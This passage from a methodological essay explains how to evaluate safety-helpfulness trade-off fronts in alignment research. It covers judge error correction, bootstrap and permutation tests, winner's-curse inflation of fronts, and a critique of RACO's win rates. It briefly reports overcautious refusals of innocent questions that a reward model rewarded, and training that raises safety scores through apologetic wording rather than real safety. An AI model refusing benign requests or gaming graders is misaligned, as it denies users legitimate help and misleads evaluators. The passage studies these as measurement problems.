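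Their shaded bands are pointwise, so each 95% interval applies to a single reasoning budget. The chance that the entire true front lies inside such a band can be well below 95%. To get a band for the whole curve, researchers can record the largest deviation across all settings in each bootstrap repetition, measured in standard errors. The 95th percentile of these largest deviations then replaces the usual multiplier of two.

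### Attainment functions from resampled prompts

Resampling the prompts used to evaluate one trained model a thousand times produces a thousand fronts. The share of these fronts that attain a given goal estimates how confident one can be that this model attains it. Plotted over all goals, these shares look like an EAF of independent runs, but that EAF estimates how often the method produces a model that attains each goal.

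Suppose a method's runs all meet the helpfulness target, and their safety scores have a mean of 85 and a standard deviation of 3. Half of the runs then attain a safety target of 85. A team trains one model, which scores 88 with a standard error of 2 from the prompts. If the team resamples the prompts, about 93% of the resampled fronts will attain the target. With four times as many prompts and the same score, 99.9% will. The team can then be nearly certain that its own model attains the target, but another training run still has a 50% chance of doing so.

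An EAF of several runs also contains prompt noise. If the runs share a set of prompts that lowers every safety score by 2 points, only about 25% of runs will appear to reach 85, and training more runs won't correct this figure. If each run has its own prompts, the errors differ between runs and widen the spread from 3 to √(9 + 4) = 3.6 points. The share of runs that appear to reach 88 then rises from 16% to 20%.

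It is better to keep the shared prompts and recompute the EAF for each bootstrap sample. Each new draw of prompts gives every run a new front, and counting the runs that reach each goal gives a new EAF. The variation in the EAF at a goal shows how much that value depends on the prompts. Resampling the runs as well adds the uncertainty from training only a few times. The number of runs is still three or five, and treating three thousand resampled fronts as separate runs in the largest-gap test would make almost any difference significant.

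### What a permutation test may exchange

The labels that a permutation test shuffles must belong to independent repetitions, so they also depend on the claim.

To compare two trained models, the test can randomly swap their answers prompt by prompt. For each prompt, it exchanges the two models' answers at all settings together with probability 1/2. It then recomputes both fronts. With 400 harmful prompts, there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible arrangements, so their number places no practical limit on how small the p-value can be. The swap makes sense only if the models' settings correspond, as when both use the same eleven weights. If one model has three settings and the other has eleven, the bootstrap is the better choice.

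A permutation test comparing two methods may swap only whole runs, each with its complete front. A run's answers share errors because of its seed, and swapping individual answers would break up those shared errors. The shuffled differences would then be too small and the real one would look exceptional, which is how the team with one model per method got its false alarms. The same rule applies to pretrained models. If a method has three pretrained models with two safety-training seeds each, and the claim covers new pretrained models, the test should swap the three pretrained models with all their runs, not the six individual runs.

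When every run gets its own random sample of prompts, each front includes its own prompt noise, so the conclusion applies to the whole range of possible prompts and not only to one shared set. But the comparison is no longer paired, so the difference between the methods must be larger, or there must be more runs, for the test to detect it.

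## Errors made by judges

Collecting more prompts, answers and training runs does not correct the judge's mistakes, because the same judge still labels every answer. Some of the judge's error is random variation, because the judge may give a different verdict when it grades the same answer again. The rest is systematic error, the gap between the judge's average verdict and the correct one. Grading each answer several times reduces only the random variation. For example, a judge that called every answer safe would have no random variation, but it would give every model a safety score of 100.

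Consistent judges can still be wrong. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tested judges on clinical cases with inserted faults, and repeated verdicts agreed 93.4% of the time. But if 1% of real cases contained a fault, only a quarter of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct.

### Correcting a score for the judge's mistakes

Let *θ* be the true share of safe answers. The judge's sensitivity, *q*₁, is the probability that it labels a safe answer safe, and its specificity, *q*₀, is the probability that it labels an unsafe answer unsafe. (Papers that treat "unsafe" as the positive label swap the two terms.) The observed share of safe answers, *p*, consists of safe answers that the judge labels correctly and unsafe ones that it misses:

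*p* = *θq*₁ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *q*₀).

Solving for *θ* gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

*θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

The denominator is Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

Suppose the observed safety score is 90%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.85. The corrected score is (0.90 + 0.85 − 1)/(0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.75/0.80, or 93.75%. This matches a sample of 1,600 answers in which 1,500 are safe. The judge wrongly rejects 75 safe answers and wrongly passes 15 unsafe ones, so it labels 1,440 answers safe, or 90%. It understates this model's safety because it mislabels more safe answers than unsafe ones. It would overstate the safety of any model whose true score was below 75%.

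Researchers rarely know the two error rates, so they need people to label a calibration sample that the judge has also graded. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that accounts for both samples. With *n* test answers, and *m*₁ safe and *m*₀ unsafe answers in the calibration sample, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

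[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + *θ*² *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁ ] / *J*².

In the example, with 400 test answers and 100 calibration answers of each kind, the standard error of the corrected score is 3.2 percentage points, compared with 1.5 from the ordinary formula for the uncorrected score. With the paper's small-sample adjustments, the 95% interval runs from about 88% to 100%. Even with unlimited test prompts, the standard error would be 2.6 points, because the judge's error rates would remain uncertain.

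In simulations of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the usual confidence intervals around uncorrected scores almost never contained the true score, except at a few values where the judge's two kinds of error cancelled. The corrected intervals contained the true score about 95% of the time.

The composition of the calibration sample matters too. When most answers are safe, the uncertainty comes mainly from the sensitivity, so people should label more safe answers than unsafe ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest a pilot with about ten answers of each kind to estimate the error rates, followed by an allocation of roughly

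*m*₀ = (1/*p* − 1) √[(1 − *q*₀)/(1 − *q*₁)] × *m*₁.

For the example this means 168 safe and 32 unsafe answers, which lowers the standard error from 3.2 to 2.8 points.

Human labels on 200 randomly chosen answers, without the judge, would give a standard error of only 1.7 points. The paper reports the same pattern on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on which of two answers is better. For all seven judges tested, human labels alone would have been more precise than the corrected score. On an easier benchmark, the corrected score was more precise.

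A related method, PPI++, combines human labels with the judge's verdicts. It starts from the average human label in the calibration sample and adds a multiple of the judge's average verdict on the test sample minus its average verdict on the calibration sample. If the judge is poor, the multiplier is close to zero and the estimate relies on the human labels.

### Errors that are the same for every model

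Suppose the judge in the example has the same sensitivity and specificity for both models at every setting. Apart from sampling noise, each observed safety score is then 15 plus 0.8 times the true score. The observed score increases with the true score, as it does for any judge with *J* above 0. The same reasoning applies to helpfulness, using the helpfulness judge's error rates. These distortions therefore don't change whether one front weakly dominates another.

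Attainment also stays the same if researchers rescale the targets, so that a safety target of 85 becomes an observed score of 83. If they keep the target at 85, they will reject some models whose true safety meets it. Even a model that is always safe has an expected observed score of only 95, so a target of 96 would look unattainable.

The distortion makes differences harder to detect. At their most cautious settings, front A's true safety rate is 90% and front B's is 85%, but the judge's labels give 87% and 83%. With 400 separate prompts for each model, the expected lead is 2.1 standard errors under the true labels but 1.6 under the judge's, just short of the one-sided 5% threshold of 1.645.

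A judge's errors can change hypervolume rankings because they distort the scores while the reference point usually stays fixed. With the reference point at (0, 0), the true hypervolumes are 7,200 for A and 7,224 for C. If the judge distorts only the safety scores, the hypervolumes become 7,035 for A and 6,979 for C, which puts A ahead. The same distortion would move (0, 0) to (15, 0). Using (15, 0) as the reference point restores C's lead, with 5,779 for C and 5,760 for A.

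Some judges distort scores much more than this. The combined judges in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) passed 16.4% of hazardous answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones, so *J* was 0.457. At those rates, a perfectly safe model would score about 62%, and a true 10-point lead would shrink to about 4.6 points. The benchmark therefore grades each model against a fixed reference system instead of relying on its absolute score. This removes much of the error shared by both systems, but not error that affects one more than the other.

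### Errors that differ between models or settings

A model's signed error is the share of its answers that the judge wrongly labels safe, minus the share that the judge wrongly labels unsafe. One model's observed safety lead over another equals its true lead plus its signed error minus the other model's. High overall accuracy does not guarantee that the two models' signed errors are close.

Partial refusals are a likely cause of unequal errors. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compared an automatic classifier with three human annotators. The annotators disagreed about some answers that the classifier labelled refusals, such as ones that asked for clarification or stated a limitation before giving partial help. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) uses one measure that counts safe partial compliance with a benign request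 as a success, and another that counts a partial refusal as an error. A model that often gives partial answers could score well on the first and badly on the second.

Suppose A's model gives such answers and B's does not. The judge mislabels 6% of A's answers on each test, counting safe ones as unsafe and helpful ones as refusals, and mislabels none of B's.

| True scores of A | Observed scores of A | Scores of B |
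|---|---|---|
| (90, 60) | (84, 54) | (85, 55) |
| (80, 75) | (74, 69) | (75, 70) |
| (60, 85) | (54, 79) | (55, 80) |

A strictly dominates B, but the observed scores show the reverse, even though the judge is right about 97% of all the answers. If the partial answers occurred only at A's middle setting, the error would move only that point of A's front inward, to (74, 69). No point of A would then match B's (75, 70), and the fronts would look incomparable.

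*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) describes a milder case, from an experiment on whether pressure from the user makes models invent facts. The automatic scorer did well overall, with an F1 score of 0.916, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six kinds of prompt. The samples were too small to show that the true rates differed. But on 300 matched cases, one kind of pressure raised false claims by 9.3 points according to the scorer's labels and by only 2.3 points according to the reference labels, with an interval that included zero. The reference labels came from another language model, so they may contain errors too.

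*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 judges and found that apologetic language alone could skew their preferences by up to 98%. A training method that taught a model to apologise might therefore raise its safety score without making it safer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that when judges assessed answers to adversarial prompts, their accuracy depended heavily on which model had written the answers, and many judges did little better than chance.

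### Sharing a calibration sample can make matters worse

Measuring a judge's error rates on one model's answers and reusing them for another's saves expensive human labeling, but the correction then can't change which model is ahead. When both scores use the same correction, the specificity in the numerator cancels, so the corrected lead is the observed lead divided by *J* (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which is positive for any useful judge. If the observed lead favors the wrong model, the correction makes it larger.

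*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this happening with multiple-choice biology questions. Two judges read the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, without the final answers, and decided whether it led to the right choice. The correct choices were known, so the true lead was also known. The results for one judge, Mistral Large, are as follows.

| Estimate of Gemma's lead | Percentage points | 95% interval |
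|---|---|---|
| True lead | 4.8 | – |
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with Qwen's calibration sample | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with a separate sample for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++ | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The judge had a *J* of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Calibrating the judge separately for each model removed the confident mistake but left an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ gave the correct direction, but its interval did not contain the true lead.

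Fiedler also derives the bias. If model A's score uses error rates measured on model B, the bias in A's corrected score is

[ *θ*(A) Δ*q*₁ − (1 − *θ*(A)) Δ*q*₀ ] / *J*(B),

where Δ*q*₁ and Δ*q*₀ are the judge's sensitivity and specificity for A minus those for B. Suppose A is truly 90% safe and B is 85% safe. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 for A and 0.95 for B, with a specificity of 0.85 for both. The bias is 0.9 × (−0.05)/0.8, or −5.6 percentage points, so A's corrected score is 84.4 and B appears safer. An equally large difference in specificity alone would shift A's score by only 0.6 points, because so few of its answers are unsafe.

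Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model, along with the difference between the two values and its confidence interval. An interval that excludes zero is strong evidence against sharing the calibration sample, but one that includes zero does not show that sharing is safe. On mathematics questions, the interval included zero and the models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction gave Qwen a significant lead of 8.9 points. Small calibration samples can easily miss a difference that matters. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between sensitivities of 0.90 and 0.95, people would need to label about 430 safe answers from each model.

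### How much the choice of judge matters

Researchers can check how far their results depend on the judge even without human labels. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) proposes a framework, total evaluation error, that divides the variance of a score among test items, judge models, the wording of the judge's instructions, temperature and repeated calls. A small pilot that combines several values of each factor shows where the variance comes from.

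In the safety application, three judges graded 141 answers from four models. Differences between the judges' average verdicts accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and their disagreements about particular answers for another 16.7%. Variation between repeated calls with the same judge and instructions accounted for less than 0.5%, so asking one judge again would have reduced the error very little. Using three judges and three versions of the instructions, instead of one of each, would halve the standard error but require nine times as many calls.

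In the safety application and another on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that included all these sources. The usual confidence intervals also became less reliable with more data. In a simulation based on Chatbot Arena, the target was the average over three judges and five sets of instructions. The 95% intervals from one judge and one set of instructions had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the target only 78% of the time because they had narrowed around that judge's own average. The target was not a human verdict, so the simulation did not test whether the judges were correct.

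These figures apply to individual scores and may overstate the uncertainty in a comparison. A lenient judge raises both models' safety scores, and much of that effect cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. A judge can still distort one model's lead if it is more lenient toward that model than the other, but Messing's framework does not yet measure this interaction between the judge and the model under test.

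Experiments with a second judge give mixed evidence on this point. In a pilot for *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), replacing the judge raised the measured overall rate of unsafe compliance from 6.4% to 17.4%, but reduced the main difference between prompt conditions only from 11.5 to 9.9 points. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026) had two judges grade 15,822 answers, and the resulting rankings of models had a correlation of 0.981. Even with such a high correlation, two closely matched models could still swap places.

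*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested one judge with 12 versions of its instructions. DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful answers ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the version. The average range across six models was smaller, at 13.4 percentage points, so the gaps between models changed too. Helpfulness scores may depend less on the judge. Al Hasan and Biswas found that two judges from different model families gave similar over-refusal rates but quite different harmful compliance rates. If this is typical, changing the judge will move a trade-off curve mainly along the safety axis.

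### Judges that also served in training

A judge's errors are especially likely to differ between methods when the judge was also used in training. If a reward model overrates some kind of answer, a language model trained on its scores can learn to give more answers of that kind, and this may happen more with some methods than with others.

Lee, Cho and Park checked whether their results depended on the reward models used in training by re-scoring every method's existing answers with new reward models for harmlessness and helpfulness. Their own method, MAESTRO, still had the outermost front on both datasets. Rewards-in-Context, a rival method, fine-tunes a model to produce answers that match reward values stated in the prompt. Under the new reward models, its front fell well inside those of the methods trained by reinforcement learning, so its earlier scores had apparently depended on the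 particular reward models it was trained to match.

The check also exposed a fault in the original reward model for harmlessness. On the HH-RLHF dataset, models told to prioritise harmlessness refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The original reward model rewarded these refusals, while the new one penalised them. The fault affected every method, so Lee, Cho and Park consider the comparison on BeaverTails cleaner, because the prompts there really are harmful.

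Re-scoring needs no new training, and here the results make it unlikely that MAESTRO's lead came only from fitting the original reward models. Re-scoring can't rule out faults that the old and new reward models share.

### What more judges and human labels can repair

Averaging several judges reduces the errors they make independently, but language models tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of *k* judges have an average correlation of *ρ*, the panel is worth about

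*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 for nine judges, which makes them worth 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring the total above 1/0.391, or 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole test.

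Varying how judges are trained may do little to make their errors independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided only as much information as 3.5 independent ones, and two judges that differed only in their training seed had more strongly correlated errors than the average pair of different models. As with repeated answers to one prompt, researchers should average the judges' verdicts on each answer, because counting each verdict as a separate observation makes a result look more certain than it is.

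Panels of judges improve grading somewhat. In the clinical study, the best single judge scored 0.81 at distinguishing faulty cases from sound ones, while six judges combined scored about 0.85. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that panels agreed better with people and were less easily swayed by superficial wording, though even the best panels remained sensitive to it. Judges with opposite tendencies might partly offset each other. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, three judges missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, while ChatGPT did the reverse. One of the three, Fanar, also had a safety filter that often stopped it from grading the worst answers. Dropping ungraded answers would make an unsafe model look safer, so researchers should report them or have people grade them.

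A human-labelled sample can reveal errors that all the judges share, but it has to cover the models and settings in the claim. In a sweep of eleven settings with two scores, the judge's error rates could differ across 22 combinations per model, and few teams can collect a calibration sample for each. A more practical method is to have people label both models' answers to the same prompts at the few settings the claim depends on, and compare those labels directly. Crayton's results support this. For one comparison, reference labels on matched cases gave a difference of 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8. Correcting the automatic scores with 48 reference labels per condition gave 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7.

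If researchers correct a whole front for the judge's errors, each bootstrap repetition should also resample the calibration answers, re-estimate the error rates and correct every score before finding the front. Otherwise the intervals will omit the uncertainty in the estimated error rates.

Correcting a judge's errors with human labels assumes that the annotators are right, but their labels can't settle what should count as safe or helpful. Annotators disagree most about partial refusals, which judges also have trouble grading. Researchers can write a rule for such answers before grading begins, or calculate the fronts under both a strict and a lenient rule. If A dominates B under only one of these rules, any claim that A dominates B should name that rule.

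## Why fronts picked from noisy scores look too good

A front leaves out every setting that another setting matches or beats on both scores. When the scores are noisy, this rule tends to keep settings that had lucky errors, so the measured front usually lies outside the one that exact scores would give. This happens even if the judge is perfect and each setting's score is right on average.

### Ten identical settings

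Suppose a method has ten settings, all with true scores of (80, 70). Each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Without these errors, the front would be the single point (80, 70). The measured scores instead form a small cloud around that point, and the front consists of the points on the cloud's upper right edge.

We can find the expected number of points on the front by ranking the settings from safest to least safe by measured safety score. The safest is always on the front. The second safest is on it only if it looks more helpful than the safest, which has a probability of 1/2. In general, the *k*th safest is on the front only if it looks the most helpful of the first *k*, which has a probability of 1/*k*. The expected number of points is therefore 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10 = 2.93.

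The points on the front always slope downwards, because a safer point must be less helpful. The chart therefore seems to show a trade-off, even though changing the setting has no effect. The largest of ten normal errors averages 1.54 standard deviations, which is about 3.1 points here, so on average the safest-looking setting appears that much safer than it is, and the most helpful-looking one that much more helpful. The mean hypervolume, measured from (0, 0), is about 6,060, compared with a true value of 5,600.

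Real sweeps usually have a smaller bias. Settings tested on the same prompts share some of their error, and the shared part favours none of them. If the errors had a correlation of 0.67, the overstatement would fall from 3.1 points to 1.8. True differences between settings reduce it too. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for candidates whose true scores are normally distributed with standard deviation *s* and whose errors have standard deviation *e*. For ten candidates, the best-looking score is too high by an average of

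1.54 × *e*² / √(*s*² + *e*²).

With *e* = 2, the overestimate is 2.2 points if *s* = 2 and 0.6 points if *s* = 10. A sweep from very permissive to very cautious therefore produces a smaller overestimate than a search through many similar settings.

Hu and Tang also measured the bias in language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. At each step the model proposed four versions, and the best replaced the current one if it scored higher on a fixed set of test items. The final score exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out items by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

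### Sweeps of different sizes

More settings mean more chances of a lucky error. Lee, Cho and Park swept eleven weights, while *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* used five. If two equally good methods had sweeps of these sizes, with identical settings and errors as in the example, the best safety score would overstate true safety by an average of 3.2 points with eleven settings and 2.3 points with five. The larger sweep would contain the highest safety score in 11/16, or 69%, of experiments. It would have both the highest safety score and the highest helpfulness score in 47% of experiments, compared with 10% for the smaller sweep.

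Giving both methods the same number of settings removes this advantage, but it requires running more computation for one method or discarding results for the other. The ranges, the spacing and the number of prompts should match too. Luck inflates the front more when a method's settings all behave alike than when they behave differently, even if both sweeps have eleven points.

Testing the same number of settings for each method also hides a real benefit if one method can easily provide more settings. Scoring the chosen settings on prompts that weren't used to select them preserves that benefit, because extra candidates no longer inflate the score.

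### Fronts that failed a second measurement

Laboratory researchers encountered this problem before language model researchers did. In *Quantum Control Experiments as a Testbed for Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithms*, Shir, Roslund and colleagues (2011) used an evolutionary algorithm to shape laser pulses that ionise molecules, aiming for a strong ion signal at low pulse intensity. The algorithm never re-measured the pulses it kept, so a pulse could survive to the end because of a lucky first measurement.

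The recorded front dominated the front for unshaped pulses. When the researchers measured the chosen pulses again, the average results were much worse, and neither front dominated the other. The most attractive compromise appeared to be an outlier. It had also displaced other pulses in a region where repeated earlier runs had found good solutions, so the error removed real options as well as adding a false one.

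In simulations, Shir and colleagues compared recorded scores with noise-free ones. On an optics problem with ten adjustable parameters and the highest noise level, the algorithm's mean hypervolume over 30 runs was 0.472 when calculated from the recorded scores and 0.447 when calculated from the noise-free scores. For a rival algorithm, the corresponding means were 0.465 and 0.421.

In a second, more stable laboratory experiment, the researchers again could not reproduce the original algorithm's front, but they could reproduce the front they got by re-measuring the surviving pulses every ten generations. Re-measuring in every generation did worse in one set of simulations, apparently because it disrupted the search.

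Noise can also misdirect the search for new settings. In *Parallel Bayesian Optimization of Multiple Noisy Objectives with Expected Hypervolume Improvement*, Daulton, Balandat and Bakshy (2021) show an algorithm using its remaining trials to improve points that only looked good because of noise. The points on the resulting fronts were clumped together and offered little choice.

### Optimistic and pessimistic fronts

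*Mind the Gap* (Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to evaluate fronts when researchers choose settings on validation data and score them on separate test data. A setting that nothing dominates on validation data may be dominated on test data. Dropping such a setting after testing would overstate the result, because a user choosing by the validation scores might have picked it. Dropping it would also reward a method for submitting as many settings as possible and keeping only those that nothing dominates on the test data.

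The optimistic front contains the chosen settings that no other chosen setting dominates on the test data. The pessimistic front contains those that dominate no other chosen setting. The approximation gap is the difference between the two fronts' hypervolumes.

| Setting | Validation scores | Test scores | Optimistic front | Pessimistic front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (90, 60) | (88, 62) | yes | yes |
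| 2 | (84, 68) | (80, 66) | no | yes |
| 3 | (80, 72) | (82, 70) | yes | no |

Setting 3 dominates setting 2 on the test data. Measured from (0, 0), the hypervolume is 6,392 on validation data, 6,112 for the optimistic front and 5,776 for the pessimistic front. The gap between the optimistic and pessimistic fronts is therefore 336.

To compare two methods, Feurer and colleagues check whether one method's pessimistic hypervolume exceeds the other's optimistic hypervolume. A stricter check is whether the first method's pessimistic front dominates the other's optimistic front. They tried the protocol on a dataset of 1,000 credit records, with 200 for validation and 200 for testing. They scored models on precision (the share of flagged cases that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases found). They tried random settings to tune a linear model and a random forest, which combines many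 decision trees.

| Settings tried | Forest, validation | Forest, pessimistic to optimistic | Linear, validation | Linear, pessimistic to optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.566 | 0.565–0.583 | 0.580 | 0.597–0.599 |
| 100 | 0.636 | 0.597–0.613 | 0.594 | 0.563–0.580 |
| 200 | 0.643 | 0.606–0.627 | 0.633 | 0.586–0.599 |
| 500 | 0.656 | 0.572–0.638 | 0.634 | 0.564–0.592 |

Validation hypervolume cannot fall as the search continues, but test results sometimes got worse. Between 200 and 500 settings, the forest's pessimistic hypervolume fell from 0.606 to 0.572, and the gap between it and the optimistic hypervolume grew to about 10% of the optimistic value. By the hypervolume check, the linear model is ahead at 50 settings, the forest at 200, and neither at 500. Feurer and colleagues also call the result at 100 settings undecided, although their published figures put the forest ahead there.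 Even at 200 settings, the forest's front did not dominate the linear model's.

This demonstration used one small dataset, and the gap misses any loss that affects all the settings equally. If both test scores were 3 points lower for every chosen setting, none would dominate another and the gap would be zero. The gap also includes noise from the test set. Three truly identical settings would have only 1.83 undominated points on average on the test data, so there would usually be a gap even though the user's choice of setting would make no difference.

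*MO-CAPO* (Büssing, Schlager and colleagues, 2026) later applied the protocol to language-model prompts that trade accuracy against running cost. The experiments covered three models and four tasks with three seeds, using 300 examples to choose prompts and 500 to test them. The new method's pessimistic hypervolume exceeded a rival's optimistic one in 5 of the 12 model-task combinations, and the reverse happened once. Its pessimistic front dominated the rival's optimistic front in only 5 of the 36 runs, and the reverse again happened once. Both methods had the same computing budget, but the new one examined up to 5.7 times as many prompts because it dropped weak ones early. The separate test set prevents those extra candidates from inflating its results.

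Büssing and colleagues also used a measure from *Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise* (Branke, 2023). The measure simulates users with different priorities who choose settings by their noisy scores, then evaluates those choices by the true scores, or by test scores when the true ones are unknown. In Branke's example, increasing the noise made ordinary R2, for which lower is better, appear to improve from 12.7 to 7.1. Branke's measure got slightly worse, from 13.0 to 13.4, as it should when users have less reliable information.

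An inflated score does not always lead to a bad choice, since the best-looking setting may still be the best. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed large collections of tuning runs that optimised a single score. They left out runs with almost no improvement to lose. In about 60% of the remaining runs, the final choice was at least as good on test data as every earlier choice, and in about 10% it was worse than the first setting tried.

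### Why averaging over seeds does not help

Suppose researchers train the method with ten identical settings, repeat this five times, pick a front from each repeat's noisy scores and average the results. The highest safety score in each repeat is about 3.1 points too high on average, so the mean of the five highest scores is too high by the same amount on average. Averaging cancels errors that are as likely to be negative as positive, but picking the highest score favours positive errors.

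The highest safety score varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, and averaging the highest scores from five runs reduces the standard error to about 0.5. The researchers would then report roughly 83.1 ± 0.5 for a method whose true score is 80.

Attainment functions have the same problem. No setting truly attains the goal (82, 70), but the measured front attains it in 56% of runs. The figure is 60% with eleven settings and 34% with five. More training runs would bring the EAFs closer to these wrong values, and would eventually make the difference between two identical methods statistically significant. Büssing and colleagues point out that attainment plots are drawn from the optimistic front, so a narrow band can hide settings that turn out to be dominated.

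Averaging each setting's scores over the five runs before picking the front reduces the errors from 2 points to 0.9 and the overstatement from 3.1 points to 1.4. It reduces only errors that are independent between runs, so errors from shared prompts remain. A single run may also fall short of the averaged front.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to choose the settings on one set of prompts and score them on another. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) uses this kind of split to find settings that meet fixed requirements, such as a minimum safety score. The method uses the first part of the data to find the front and rank its settings by how likely they are to meet the requirements. It then tests them in that order on the second part and stops at the first failure. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter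 Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, prove that the settings that pass meet all the requirements with the chosen confidence, such as 95%. The proof relies on choosing the settings and their order without using the second part.

Splitting the data makes both the choice and the final scores less precise. With 400 harmful prompts, a safety score of 90 has a standard error of 1.5 points, which rises to 2.1 if only 200 are left for scoring. Schneider and colleagues cite a study of 118 datasets in which holding out a separate selection set led to worse final models. Hu and Tang found that using 64 fresh items removed the average bias from a reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

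Testing on fresh prompts also does not correct for a lucky training seed, so a claim about the training method still requires retraining the chosen settings with new seeds.

Fixing the settings in advance, as with the matched pairs in a dominance test, avoids selection and leaves every prompt available for scoring. However, the planned settings may miss the method's best trade-offs.

Another option is to correct for selection statistically. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) gives a method that adjusts a single winner's score by a large amount when many candidates are close and by almost nothing when one is far ahead. Hu and Tang used a simpler correction, shrinking each winner's measured advantage over the other candidates according to the estimated noise. With 16 items, this reduced the average error in that advantage from 5.0 points to 0.6. Both corrections apply to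 one winner on one score, so neither is enough to correct a whole front.

Researchers can report the dominated points as well, whichever remedy they use. This makes the chart more crowded but needs no new data. In the example with identical settings, plotting all ten points would show a cloud around (80, 70), whereas the front alone shows about three points on a downward slope.

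## What alignment benchmark comparisons support

Papers on alignment training that claim a better trade-off usually support the claim with a chart of fronts and a table of scores. How much of the claim this evidence supports depends on how many prompts and training runs the scores are based on, and on whether the measures distinguish a front that is better throughout from one that crosses the front it is compared with.

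### Win rates from a small set of questions

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* proposes RACO, a training method that learns from pairs of answers labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness. When the two sets of labels would push the model in conflicting directions, RACO corrects the update to try to improve both objectives, and limits the correction so that an objective with little weight can't dominate. The paper claims consistently better trade-offs than two rival methods. Its evidence on safety is a set of trade-off curves for four small models, each using five weightings of the objectives, and 24 win rates, one for each model and rival at three of those weightings. GPT-5.1 judged the answers.

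The paper doesn't say how many questions this evaluation used, but GPT-5.1 probably compared answers to 83. The win rates are multiples of 1/166, to within about a hundredth of a percentage point, which fits 83 questions if each tie counted as half a win or the judge saw each pair in both orders. RACO's evaluation also used the judging prompts and rubric of an earlier project, Safe RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) used prompts from the same project's code repository, and its win rates on them are all multiples of 1/83.

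The win rates for one of the four models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, are as follows.

| Helpfulness weight | Against one rival | Against the other |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 63.86% | 78.92% |
| 0.5 | 50.60% | 59.03% |
| 0.8 | 53.01% | 66.27% |

With 83 questions and no ties, the standard error of RACO's 53% win rate is √(53 × 47/83), or 5.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from 42% to 64%. Counting each tie as half a win lowers the variance per question from *p*(1 − *p*) to *p*(1 − *p*) − *t*/4, where *p* is the win rate and *t* is the share of comparisons that are ties. Two of the trained models in the 2025 paper tied on 45% of the questions, and at that rate RACO's interval would run from 45% to 61%. Both intervals include 50%, the rate for two equally good models. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true win rate of 53% from 50%, the researchers would need about 2,200 questions without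 ties.

Without ties, a win rate must be above about 61% to differ significantly from 50%. Three of the six rates in the table exceed that threshold. All six would have to exceed it to support the paper's claim that RACO "consistently outperforms" its rivals on this model. On another model, Gemma3-4B-Instruct, four of the six rates are below 50%.

The paper attributes such results to the judge's instructions, which put harmlessness first. At high harmlessness weights, RACO's models are slightly less harmless than their rivals and much more helpful. Unless RACO makes up the shortfall at another setting, the rivals reach some safety targets that RACO does not. In that case the fronts would be incomparable, even if most users preferred RACO's.

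Win rates at equal weights also fail to separate which method has the better front from where each weight puts the model on its front. Suppose two methods both have front A, with the points (90, 60), (80, 75) and (60, 85), but a helpfulness weight of 0.8 gives (80, 75) with the first method and (60, 85) with the second. A judge who puts harmlessness first will tend to prefer the first method, although the two fronts are identical.

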